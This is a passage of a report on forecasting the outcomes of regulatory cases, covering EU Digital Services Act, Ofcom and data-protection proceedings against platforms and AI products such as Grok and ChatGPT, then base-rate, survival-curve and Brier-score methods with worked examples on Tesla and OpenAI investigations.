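The Commission's preliminary findings of July 2024 covered only some of the charges. They concerned the transparency of X's advertising, researchers' access to its data, and the blue checkmarks, which suggested that X had verified an account. Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* notes that the inquiry into illegal content and the manipulation of information continued. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents and asked for access to some of its software interfaces.

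The European Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the three breaches. Seven weeks later, the Commission widened the unresolved part of its 2023 case to cover X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. That part of the case had been open for 1,083 days by December 5, 2026.

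Even the decided part of the case isn't quite over, because X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the compliance plan it had to submit. The Commission approved the plan's measures on advertising and researchers' data in July 2026, 222 days after the fine (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026).

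X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). No court has yet ruled on a fine under the Act. The General Court has ruled against Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat in related challenges to the Commission's decisions to designate them as very large platforms, although Peers notes that Zalando and Amazon have appealed. Those cases were about which companies the rules cover, so they are weak evidence about whether the courts will uphold X's fine.

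The base rate a forecaster should use depends on what counts as the end of a case. The Commission fined X in the 2023 case in December 2025 but has not yet closed that case. If only a complete ending counts, TikTok Lite is the one certain example among the 16, or 6%. Adding AliExpress and Temu, where a fine may have settled everything that remained, gives 19%. If any binding decision counts, the rate is 38%.

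### Commitments that ended a case, and commitments that didn't

TikTok Lite was a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. On April 22, 2024, the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to impose interim measures to stop the rewards during the inquiry. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. It then promised to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently, according to Cullen International (2024), and the Commission made the promise binding in August.

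The case took only 105 days because little was in dispute. The charge concerned one new feature, which TikTok could drop without changing its main product. Few companies under investigation can resolve a case so easily.

AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, offered commitments too, but the case lasted much longer. The Commission accepted them after 461 days and on the same day issued preliminary findings on the issues they left unresolved. After another 397 days it imposed the €550 million fine, the largest under the Act so far.

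Most commitments have likewise settled only part of a case. In December 2025 TikTok agreed to show complete advertisements in its public archive and to update it within 24 hours. Its recommender systems, age checks and handling of elections stayed under investigation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Commitments that became binding on November 30, 2026 give Meta four months to make it easier for users to report illegal content and appeal its moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Three days later, in the same proceedings, the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of such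 ads in the millions.

An offer of commitments doesn't rule out a fine either. The Commission judged the four pornography sites' coordinated offer insufficient, according to a *Financial Times* article cited in Urfi (2026), *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat*. Officials expected to fine the companies anyway for their past conduct, and the bargaining was over the amount. A headline saying that a company "seeks a settlement" with the Commission should therefore lower the probability of a fine only a little.

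### What preliminary findings predict

Preliminary findings are the most informative step that outsiders can see. The Commission has at least partly resolved five sets so far, each with a fine or commitments. Fines followed the findings after 304 days for Temu, 397 for AliExpress and 511 for X. Commitments followed after 204 days for TikTok's advertising archive and 402 for Meta's reporting tools.

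If the pornography cases keep to the pace of the three fines, the decisions will come between late January and August 2027. At the same pace, a decision on Meta's addictive design, the subject of the July 2026 findings according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), would come between May and December 2027. Both ranges rest on three cases, and others could take longer. The October 2025 findings against TikTok had led to no known decision after 407 days. The most recent findings against the company, in November 2026, concern the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed and came 33 months after that case opened (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

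When the Commission finds a breach, the company must still satisfy the Commission afterwards. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the plan that the Commission accepted from Temu in October, 151 days after the fine. Temu must study how its recommendations may spread illegal goods and produce an interim assessment within four months.

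### The Commission's case on Grok

The Grok investigation is the closest match in this record for a forecast about an AI product. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may have failed to assess and reduce the risks of building Grok into its platform, including sexualized images of real people and possible child sexual abuse material. X may also have failed to send the Commission a risk assessment before it introduced the Grok features. Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) traces these duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the Act.

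Unlike in the TikTok Lite case, the Commission did not threaten X with interim measures. It saw no need for immediate action because X kept adjusting its filters (heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*), but the case continued.

Based on the public evidence, the Commission looks likely to find X in breach of the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk, but she cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 such images. X's best defense may be that Grok is a separate service outside the scope of its reports. Vergnolle, a law scholar, disagrees, arguing that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system, which the Act also covers. The Commission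 has not yet ruled on this, and a court may eventually have to.

She also warns that the US government is pressing the EU to enforce the Act less. The Commission still fined Temu and AliExpress in 2026, but both companies are Chinese. The only American company it has fined under the Act is X, in December 2025, and a decision in the Grok case would be its second against X's owner.

The Grok investigation has gone 313 days without preliminary findings, which means little. The Commission took 207 days to issue them in the first X case, 270 for Temu, 303 for the pornography sites, 451 for TikTok, 542 for Meta's advertising case and 713 for Meta's case on minors. A fine over Grok before the end of 2027 is possible, but if findings had come on December 5, 2026, and a fine had followed the median 397 days later, it would have arrived in January 2028.

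### Ofcom under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom opens many more cases, mostly against much smaller companies. Many came from a program on age checks that it started in January 2025 (Ofcom, *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). Ofcom had issued six penalties by January 2026 and has fined companies since, so the total for December 2026 is at least seven. The number of investigations has also grown.

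Ofcom does not seem to publish a total for cases that closed after a company made changes. Someone could count them in about a day, because each investigation has its own page with an opening date, a status and a history of updates. They would first have to decide how to classify sites that respond by blocking visitors from Britain, as several file-sharing services did in 2025. Such a case ends without a fine, but the service has withdrawn from Britain without becoming any safer.

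| Ofcom investigations | Number |
|---|---|
| Platforms investigated, by January 2026 | More than 90 |
| Fines, by January 2026 | 6 |
| Fines, by December 2026 | At least 7 |
| Closed after changes or after blocking British users | Some; no published total |
| Large cases known to be open in autumn 2026 | X (Grok), Pornhub, Meta |

A company can still be fined after making the required change. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having had no age checks, although the site had installed them by then. It fined the provider another £30,000 for not answering a binding request for information (Ofcom (2026)). The second fine resembles NHTSA's fines for late reporting, and a regulator can prove a failure to answer more easily than it can prove harm.

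Ofcom began investigating large companies later. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into the age checks of Aylo, which runs Pornhub (Ofcom (2026)), six months after the Commission's preliminary findings against the same site. On October 6 Ofcom opened one into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)). The finished cases mostly involve obscure pornography and file-sharing sites, so a fine rate based on them would be a poor guide to how Ofcom treats companies with large legal departments.

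### Ofcom's investigation of X, eleven months on

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. The case was still open at its last update in October, but its scope had narrowed. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it originally covered duties to protect all users from illegal content, such as intimate images shared without consent, and duties to protect children from harmful content, such as pornography.

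While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to accounts that X had not verified as adult. The gap appeared only under specific conditions and was unrelated to the reports about Grok. X closed it immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children without making a finding, but may return to it if new information emerges.

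This is an informal fix within a case that is still open, so anyone tracking only the case's status would miss it. The outcome also differs from the fine on the pornography provider, which had no checks at all.

Ofcom said it was concentrating on illegal content so it could move quickly. But nine months after opening the investigation, it was still deciding whether it had reasonable grounds to allege a failure. It had yet to make a provisional or final decision, so a fine by the end of 2026 was already very unlikely. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year. By December 5, the investigation had been open for 327 days.

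X is also under looser supervision in Britain. In October it gave Ofcom the first of its quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content flagged by users (Ofcom (2026)). A regulator can obtain such reports without a finding or a fine, and a count of formal investigations would leave them out.

### Data-protection cases on AI products

European data-protection authorities began investigating chatbots before either of the newer laws applied to them. They enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or Britain's version of it, which requires companies to have a legal basis for using people's data and to take special care with children's data. The set of cases is small, covering the five best-known products or disputes.

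| Authority and product | Opened | Ending, or latest known step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: Replika, a companion chatbot | Order to stop using Italians' data, February 2023 | €5 million fine, announced May 2025 | 27 months |
| Italy: ChatGPT | Similar order, March 2023 | €15 million fine, announced December 2024; annulled by a court, March 2026 | 21 months to the fine, 36 to the annulment |
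| Britain: Snap's My AI | June 2023 | Closed without a penalty, May 2024 | 11 months |
| Ireland: X users' posts as training data for Grok | Court application, August 2024 | Ended by X's undertaking, September 2024 | 4 weeks |
| Ireland: the same subject, as a formal inquiry | April 2025 | Inquiry opened | 20 months so far |
| Ireland: Grok's sexualized images | February 2026 | Inquiry opened | 9 months so far |

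Two of the four finished cases ended in a fine and two in changes by the company. The median duration was about 16 months. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how much an early intervention can differ from a final decision.

Italy's authority, the Garante, began its ChatGPT case with an emergency order, and OpenAI made the service unavailable in the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information, adding a way to object to the use of their data for training and asking their age. The investigation continued, and the Garante fined OpenAI 20 months after the service returned. A court in Rome later annulled the fine, so a dataset compiled in 2025 would include a fine that one compiled in late 2026 would not. The recorded outcome of the FTC's case against Rytr also depends on when the data were collected, because the FTC withdrew its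 order.

In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection authority, issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap because it suspected that the company had not properly assessed the risks My AI posed to children. The office closed the inquiry after Snap produced a more thorough assessment. The inquiry ended without a penalty or a binding commitment, whereas every set of preliminary findings that the European Commission has resolved led to one or the other.

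Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X because the company has its European base in Dublin. In August 2024 it went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days. That settled the immediate dispute but left open whether the earlier use had been lawful, which became the subject of the 2025 inquiry. By February 2026 the Irish authority, Ofcom, the European Commission and Britain's data-protection office all had cases on Grok's images, so one product can appear in the record several times. The outcomes of these cases are far from independent, because they all depend on the same events and on what X did next.

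### No known proceeding under the EU AI Act

No formal proceeding under the EU's AI Act was publicly known by December 5, 2026, so there is no base rate for how these proceedings end. This is different from a rate of 0%, which would mean that regulators had opened cases and all of them had ended without action.

The absence is also only weak evidence that the Commission will be lenient. Its power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began only on August 2, 2026, 125 days earlier. The ban on AI tools that "undress" people in photographs took effect at the start of December, the week Vergnolle wrote. The record under the Digital Services Act was almost the same at that point. The Commission opened its first proceedings about 115 days after the first platforms' duties began, and it issued no fine for another two years.

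The AI Act has no cases against model developers yet, so anyone who needs a probability now has to take one from a regime with a record. The obvious choice is the European Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see illegal content on a platform, while the AI Act's duties on model developers concern documents and safety tests that outsiders rarely see. This report covers methods for regimes with no cases alongside its other calculations.

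AI companies can also face European cases under the older law. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to Peers, and Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* puts the total number of designations at 28 after that decision. Duties begin four months after designation, so OpenAI's start around December 2026. The shortest time the Commission has taken from designation to formal proceedings is 153 days, against Temu. Most other proceedings took most of a year or longer to open, and many designated services have never faced any. A forecast that the Commission will open a case against ChatGPT by mid-2027 should be well below one half, unless an information request or a scandal comes first.

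Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators could enforce existing ones more vigorously. The Grok case partly supports her view, because the Commission, Ofcom and the data-protection authorities all found a legal basis for a case within about five weeks, and none of them needed the AI Act.

### Endings by regulator

| Regulator and law | Cases | Fines | Commitments or changes by the company | Without a result | Median time to a first result |
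|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | 16 | 3, in 3 cases | 4 | 10 | 615 days |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | More than 90 | At least 7 | Some; no published total | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data-protection authorities, selected AI products | 6 | 2, one annulled | 2 | 2 | About 16 months |
| Any authority, AI Act | 0 known | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The Commission's row adds up to 17 because AliExpress is counted under both commitments and fines. The data-protection row has its own bias toward cases that made news, since those are the ones people remember and list.

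### How a young regime misleads

The median of 615 days for the Commission will almost certainly rise. Anyone who had calculated it earlier would have seen it rise already.

| Date of the calculation | Proceedings opened | With a binding decision | Median days to the first decision | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 8 | 1 | 105 | 0 |
| June 30, 2025 | 12 | 2 | 283 | 0 |
| December 31, 2025 | 12 | 4 | 558 | 1 |
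| December 5, 2026 | 16 | 6 | 615 | 3 |

When a regime is one year old, no finished case can have taken longer than a year, so average durations calculated from finished cases are too short. A forecaster using only the cases finished by the end of 2024 would have concluded that the Commission settles every case in three and a half months and never fines anyone. By 2026 the slower cases had begun to finish, though the Commission had not changed its methods.

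The mix of endings was distorted, as were the durations. A company that agrees to a change can resolve a charge before the regulator has written its findings, as TikTok did. A fine requires findings, the company's reply and a decision that will hold up in court. Settlements therefore come before fines in any new regime.

Ofcom's record is at an earlier stage of the same process. By December 5, 2026, the British duties on illegal content had been in force for 628 days and the duties to protect children for 498. An Ofcom case that took as long as the Commission's median could barely have ended under the illegal content duties, and could not have ended under the child protection duties. A large share of the finished cases involved small sites that ignored Ofcom or gave in quickly.

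Comparing cases of a similar age reduces the problem. Of the eight proceedings that the Commission opened by the end of 2024, six (75%) have had a binding decision. None of the eight opened since has had one, but the oldest of these had been open for 557 days, and only two of the six decisions in the older group came sooner than that. For a new European case against an AI company, 75% within about two to two and a half years is a better starting point than the 38% for all 16 cases or the zero for the newer group. The 75% still rests on eight cases against five companies, and in four of the six with a decision, part of the case was still open when the first decision came.

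## Calculating a forecast from past cases

A forecast concerns one unfinished case and usually a date, such as whether Tesla will recall Full Self-Driving within a year. To calculate one from the base rate for a group of finished cases, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, adjust for small samples and allow for cases that are still open.

### Evidence that base rates improve forecasts

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict badly because they concentrate on the details of the case in front of them (the "inside view") and neglect how similar cases turned out (the "outside view"). Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's best-known example. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's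 curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

The expert already knew all this when making the first estimate, and was simply asked a different question the second time. Flyvbjerg also describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and its average rating was 20% lower but still too high.

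In Flyvbjerg's own field, transport, rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. This is strong evidence against the usual method, but it doesn't show that base rates do better, because none of the several hundred forecasts he reviewed used them.

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, tested the method by leaving out one road project at a time and using the others to calculate a budget increase that should be enough half the time. It was enough for nine of the 18 projects, and an increase meant to be enough 80% of the time was enough for 14. The test could hardly have failed, because if 18 projects have different overruns, exactly nine will always fall below the median of the other 17. A useful test would have predicted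 later projects from earlier ones.

Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for hundreds of world events and researchers score the results. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) cites two studies of them. Chang and colleagues (2016) gave some forecasters less than an hour of training, which included base rates. Over four years, these forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than an untrained group, but the training also covered other topics, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from base rates. Karvetski and colleagues (2021) analyzed forecasters' written explanations and found that the best forecasters referred to comparable cases more often, though they may have done better because of other good habits.

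Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving toward an estimate based on the details of the case, in proportion to how well such estimates have predicted past results. Suppose a forecaster who has read the Tesla file thinks a recall is 80% likely, the base rate is 54%, and the forecaster's past estimates have had a correlation of 0.3 with the results. The adjusted forecast is 54 + 0.3 × (80 − 54), or about 62%.

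Project planners tend to be optimistic about their own projects, but people who follow an investigation may well expect punishment too often and too soon, because they mostly read about crashes and injuries.

### One case, many reference classes

The main objection to base rates is that every case belongs to many classes. In the 19th century, the logician John Venn illustrated the problem with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption. His life expectancy could be estimated from the records of all Englishmen over fifty or of all consumptives, and the answers would differ. Theising (2024) notes in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* that Kahneman and Tversky gave no instructions for choosing a class beyond using similar cases.

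For the investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, the counts from earlier sections give very different answers:

| Reference class | Cases with a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All NHTSA investigations closed from 2009 to May 2021 | 309 of 577 | 54% |
| Investigations opened since 2015 (ForCar) | not published | 46% |
| Driving software, known outcomes | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Driver assistance only | 1 of 4 | 25% |
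| Driver assistance, upgraded to an engineering analysis | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Theising tested ways of choosing the class with data on 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019. He predicted sales growth from classes of similar companies, then checked which definitions of "similar" gave forecasts that matched what happened. Past profit margins and past sales growth worked well. Combining more variables into a few summary measures improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked.

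He also required every class to have at least 20 members. None of the driving-software classes is close to that size, so a forecaster can't test them this way. The 577 older investigations are enough to show whether, for example, the type of case or the number of injuries at opening predicts a recall.

### Combining a general rate with a few close cases

A forecaster can combine 577 loosely similar cases with four very similar ones using a standard statistical method, the beta-binomial update.

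Let *p* be the unknown chance that a case of this kind ends in a recall. Before looking at the close cases, the forecaster uses a beta distribution, a curve proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, to describe which values of *p* are plausible. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The distribution acts like a record of *a* + *b* past cases, of which *a* ended in a recall and *b* did not.

If *k* of *n* close cases ended in a recall, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the original beta distribution gives an expression proportional to *p*ᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is another beta distribution with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *k* in place of *b*. The new forecast is its average, (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

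If the general rate of 54% is worth ten cases, then *a* is 5.4, *b* is 4.6 and the forecast is (5.4 + *k*)/(10 + *n*). For driver assistance, with one recall in four cases, this gives 6.4/14, or 46%. The result depends on how many cases the general rate is worth:

| Close cases | Share on their own | General rate worth 5 cases | Worth 10 | Worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, 1 of 4 | 25% | 41% | 46% | 52% |
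| All driving software, 6 of 9 | 67% | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Driverless systems, 5 of 5 | 100% | 77% | 69% | 58% |

The weight reflects how much the forecaster thinks recall rates vary between kinds of cases. A weight of 50 means that the rates for different kinds typically lie within about seven percentage points of 54%, a weight of 10 within about 15 points, and a weight of 5 within about 20. Ten is a reasonable guess for driving software, which clearly differs from tailgates and seat belts but is investigated by the same office under the same law. A researcher could replace the guess by sorting the 577 cases by component and measuring how much the rates vary.

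The formula also prevents overconfidence, since five recalls in five driverless cases give a forecast of 69% instead of 100%. But it can't correct for a badly chosen general rate.

### When no case has finished

With no close cases, *k* and *n* are both zero, and the formula returns the general rate unchanged. A forecast for a new regime such as the EU's AI Act therefore depends entirely on which cases the forecaster takes the general rate from.

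The European Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests a starting forecast of 75% that an AI Act proceeding will end in a binding decision within about two to two and a half years. Because the AI Act covers different duties, that rate should count for only as much as a few observed cases, such as four. With that weight, the plausible range for the true rate is wide, from about 37% to 98%. If the first AI Act proceeding ended in a decision, the forecast for the next would rise to 80%, and if it ended without one, the forecast would fall to 60%.

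This is the chance of a decision once a proceeding exists. To estimate the chance of a decision against a particular company, a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that the Commission opens a proceeding against that company.

### Cases that are still open

Durations need a different method, because we know only that an open case will last longer than its current age. Suppose a regulator has opened eight investigations, and a recall ends a case immediately. Three ended in a recall, after 4, 8 and 12 months. Two closed without one, after 6 and 15 months. The other three are still open, after 10, 18 and 24 months.

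The five finished cases lasted nine months on average, and 60% had a recall. Both figures exclude the three open cases, which have all lasted more than nine months already.

A *survival curve* uses all eight cases. It starts at 100%, and each time a case ends, it drops by a fraction of its current height equal to one divided by the number of cases still running just before that point. An open case counts as running until the age it had reached when the data stop, then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. The *cumulative incidence* of each ending is the sum of the drops from cases that ended that way.

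| Age in months | Cases running | What happens | Still open | Recall by this age | Closed without recall by this age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Recall | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 7 | Closure without recall | 75.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 6 | Recall | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5 | Data stop, case open | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 4 | Recall | 46.9% | 40.6% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 3 | Closure without recall | 31.3% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
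| 18 | 2 | Data stop, case open | 31.3% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| 24 | 1 | Data stop, case open | 31.3% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

At 12 months, four cases are still running and one of them ends in a recall, so a quarter of the 62.5% still open, or 15.6 percentage points, moves to the recall column. The median duration is 12 months, because that is when the open share first falls below one half. The median for finished cases alone is eight months.

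The last three columns always add up to 100%. A common mistake is to calculate each ending separately, treating cases that ended the other way as still open. This gives 45% for recalls and 43% for closures without a recall, which add up to 119% with the 31% still open.

An average can also include the open cases. If the chance of closing is the same every month, the best estimate of the average duration is the total time all cases have run divided by the number that have closed. Here that is 97 months divided by five, or about 19 months, more than twice the average of the finished cases.

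The driving-software investigations show the same gap. The eight with a known closing date lasted about 630 days on average. Four others were open at their latest known step. Counting their days to December 5, 2026 brings the total for all twelve to about 7,530 days, or roughly 940 days per closing.

These methods assume that open cases will behave as older cases did at the same age. This is reasonable if the cases are open only because they started recently. The assumption fails if the regulator has become slower, as NHTSA has, or if the cases are open because they are difficult. Missing results also affect company data. In the data Theising and colleagues used, only 48% of observations still had a result ten years later, so any ten-year forecast from them mainly describes the companies that survived.

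### Worked example: Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its engineering analysis of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility on March 18, 2026. A forecaster on that day might have asked how likely Tesla was to recall the software within 12 months.

If cases close at a constant rate, the chance that a case closes within *t* days is 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average duration. Engineering analyses lasted an average of 539 days in the complete record and 1,001 days in the inspector general's small sample. The chance of closing within 365 days is 49% using the first average and 31% using the second. Multiplying by the 54% recall share gives a 27% or 16% chance of closing with a recall in that time.

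By December 5, 2026, 262 of those days had passed. If the case was still open without a recall, only 103 days remained, and the chances are much lower:

| | Average of 539 days | Average of 1,001 days |
|---|---|---|
| On March 18, 2026: closes within 12 months | 49% | 31% |
| Closes within 12 months with a recall | 27% | 16% |
| On December 5, 2026: closes by March 18, 2027 | 17% | 10% |
| Closes by March 18, 2027 with a recall | 9% | 5% |

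With a constant closing rate, an investigation still open on December 5, 2026 again has a 49% or 31% chance of closing in the next 12 months. The chance of a recall by December 5, 2027 would then be 27% or 16%.

Each step of this calculation has a weakness:

- **The constant rate.** Engineers need months of data before they can close a case, so few analyses close early. If none closed in the first six months and the averages stayed the same, the chance of closing within 12 months of the upgrade would fall to 40% or 20%. But the chance of closing in the 103 days that remained in December would rise to 25% or 12%.
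- **The averages.** The 539 days is probably too short for a new case, and the 1,001 days comes from about five cases. The three engineering analyses of driver-assistance systems have run for about 1,640 days between them, if Ford's is still open, and only one has closed. That favors the longer average, though one closing is very little evidence.
- **The recall share.** The 54% covers every type of case, and nobody has published a share for engineering analyses alone. That share is probably higher, because NHTSA upgrades the cases that concern it most. The four finished driver-assistance cases pull the other way, to 46%.
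- **The multiplication.** Multiplying assumes that quick cases are as likely to end in a recall as slow ones. If companies that accept a recall settle sooner, the true chance of an early recall is higher.
- **The date of the recall.** In engineering analyses the recall came an average of 66 days before the closing. For a new analysis this raises the 12-month chance from 27% to about 30%. It makes almost no difference in December, because a case that was about to close with a recall would probably already have had one.

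The share of investigations that end in a recall affects the forecast less than their average duration does. If the share is 46%, the chance of a recall by December 5, 2027 is 22% or 14%, depending on the average duration used. If the share is 70%, an assumed figure for engineering analyses, the chance is 34% or 21%.

The documents in the case suggest a slow pace. NHTSA did not send Tesla its main list of 24 questions until July 2, 106 days after the upgrade, with answers due on August 12. In one question, NHTSA asked whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, is accurate, including a claim that the system can drive in "whiteout conditions". It also asked whether Tesla intends to file a recall for each software change and, if not, why. NHTSA asks this routinely, so the question is not a sign that a recall is close.

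Other evidence makes an eventual recall more likely. NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's answers, and it believes gaps in the company's data could have led to underreporting. In the Autopilot case, Tesla filed its recall 552 days after the upgrade. The same interval here would end in September 2027.

With the longer average and a recall share of about 70%, the chance of a recall is roughly 7% by March 18, 2027, and 20% by December 5, 2027. The chance of a recall at some point is perhaps 60% to 70%.

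### Worked example: the states and OpenAI

The data for forecasting the outcome of the 42-state investigation of OpenAI are much poorer. States rarely announce that they have dropped a case, and few investigations are comparable, so a forecaster can offer a range at most.

*OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI received the states' subpoena on June 12, 2026. The subpoena covered advertising, techniques for keeping users engaged, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and models' tendency to flatter users. The states could settle on some of these subjects and continue with others, so the forecast question needs a precise definition. One version is whether, by December 31, 2027 (391 days after December 5, 2026), at least 20 attorneys general will announce a joint settlement with OpenAI over harm to users.

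The low end comes from the closest cases, which involve harm to children and other users. The states' case against Meta took 1,742 days to reach a joint settlement. Their investigation of TikTok has run for about as long without one, and the OpenAI investigation had run for 176 days. Together, the three cases total about 3,660 days with one joint settlement. At that rate, the chance of a joint settlement in the next 391 days is about 10%.

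The high end assumes that the OpenAI case has already skipped the slow first stage, because ten states have sued. Meta settled 1,037 days after it was sued. If cases like this take 1,037 days on average to end, there is a 31% chance that this one ends by the deadline. If 85% of endings are joint settlements, the chance of a joint settlement by then is 27%.

The company's position could push the forecast either way. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to go public, and investors dislike unresolved lawsuits. On the other hand, the suits are in ten different state courts. About 15% is a sensible single figure, but 10% or 25% would also be reasonable.

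The chance that at least one state settles with OpenAI by the same date must be at least as high, because a joint settlement would also count. It is probably much higher, since Alabama and Texas have already made their own deals with TikTok and Meta.

A third version, whether any member of the coalition will sue, may already have an answer. Bernard and Hendrix do not identify the eight states that sued in October as members. But if all 42 members are states or the District of Columbia, only nine of those 51 jurisdictions are outside the coalition. Ten states have sued, so at least one of them must be a member. (The argument fails if the 42 include enough US territories.)

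### How the wording changes the answer

The same investigation can have a very high or a very low probability attached to it, depending on the question. For the Tesla case, the approximate answers for the year to December 5, 2027 are:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will Tesla change how its software handles poor visibility? | Above 90% |
| Will NHTSA close the engineering analysis? | 31% to 49% |
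| Will Tesla file a recall for this defect? | About 20% |
| Will Tesla agree to a penalty over this defect? | About 1% |

The first figure is based on the nine finished driving-software cases, and the company changed its software in all of them. In this case, Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to NHTSA and months before the investigation opened. The last figure is low because large penalties are rare, usually come from other types of case and take years.

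If a forecast question asks whether NHTSA will close a case and gives the case number, an upgrade could count as a closing. NHTSA lists preliminary evaluation PE24031 as closed on March 18, 2026, the day the agency upgraded it, making the investigation more serious. A question about the "investigation" should say that an upgrade does not count as a closing.

The public may also learn of a genuine closing a few days late. NHTSA's summary of Tesla's braking case gives June 29, 2026 as the closing date, but Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency announced the closing on July 2. Anyone writing a forecasting question with a June 30 deadline should specify which date counts.

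Partial decisions matter most in Europe, where a question about "a decision against X" would have resolved in December 2025, but a question about the end of the same case would still be open.

A good question therefore specifies the event, the deadline, the source that will settle it, and how it resolves if nothing becomes public. The last point is essential for the FTC and the states. "Will the FTC drop its investigation of OpenAI?" may never have a public answer, but "Will the FTC announce a complaint or settlement by the end of 2027?" will have one by January 1, 2028. A deadline also settles how to count open cases, because a case still running on that date counts as a "no".

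### Scoring forecasts afterwards

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of a recall scores 0.04 if there is no recall and 0.64 if there is one. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, which is best, when the forecast equals the true chance, and a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

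A small test of this section's methods forecasts each of the nine finished driving-software cases using only the cases whose outcomes were already known. It runs from the first Autopilot closure in 2017 to the closing of the braking case in 2026. The general rate counts as much as ten cases.

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always the general rate of 54% | 0.238 |
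| General rate, updated with all earlier driving-software cases | 0.247 |
| General rate, updated separately for driver assistance and driverless systems | 0.205 |

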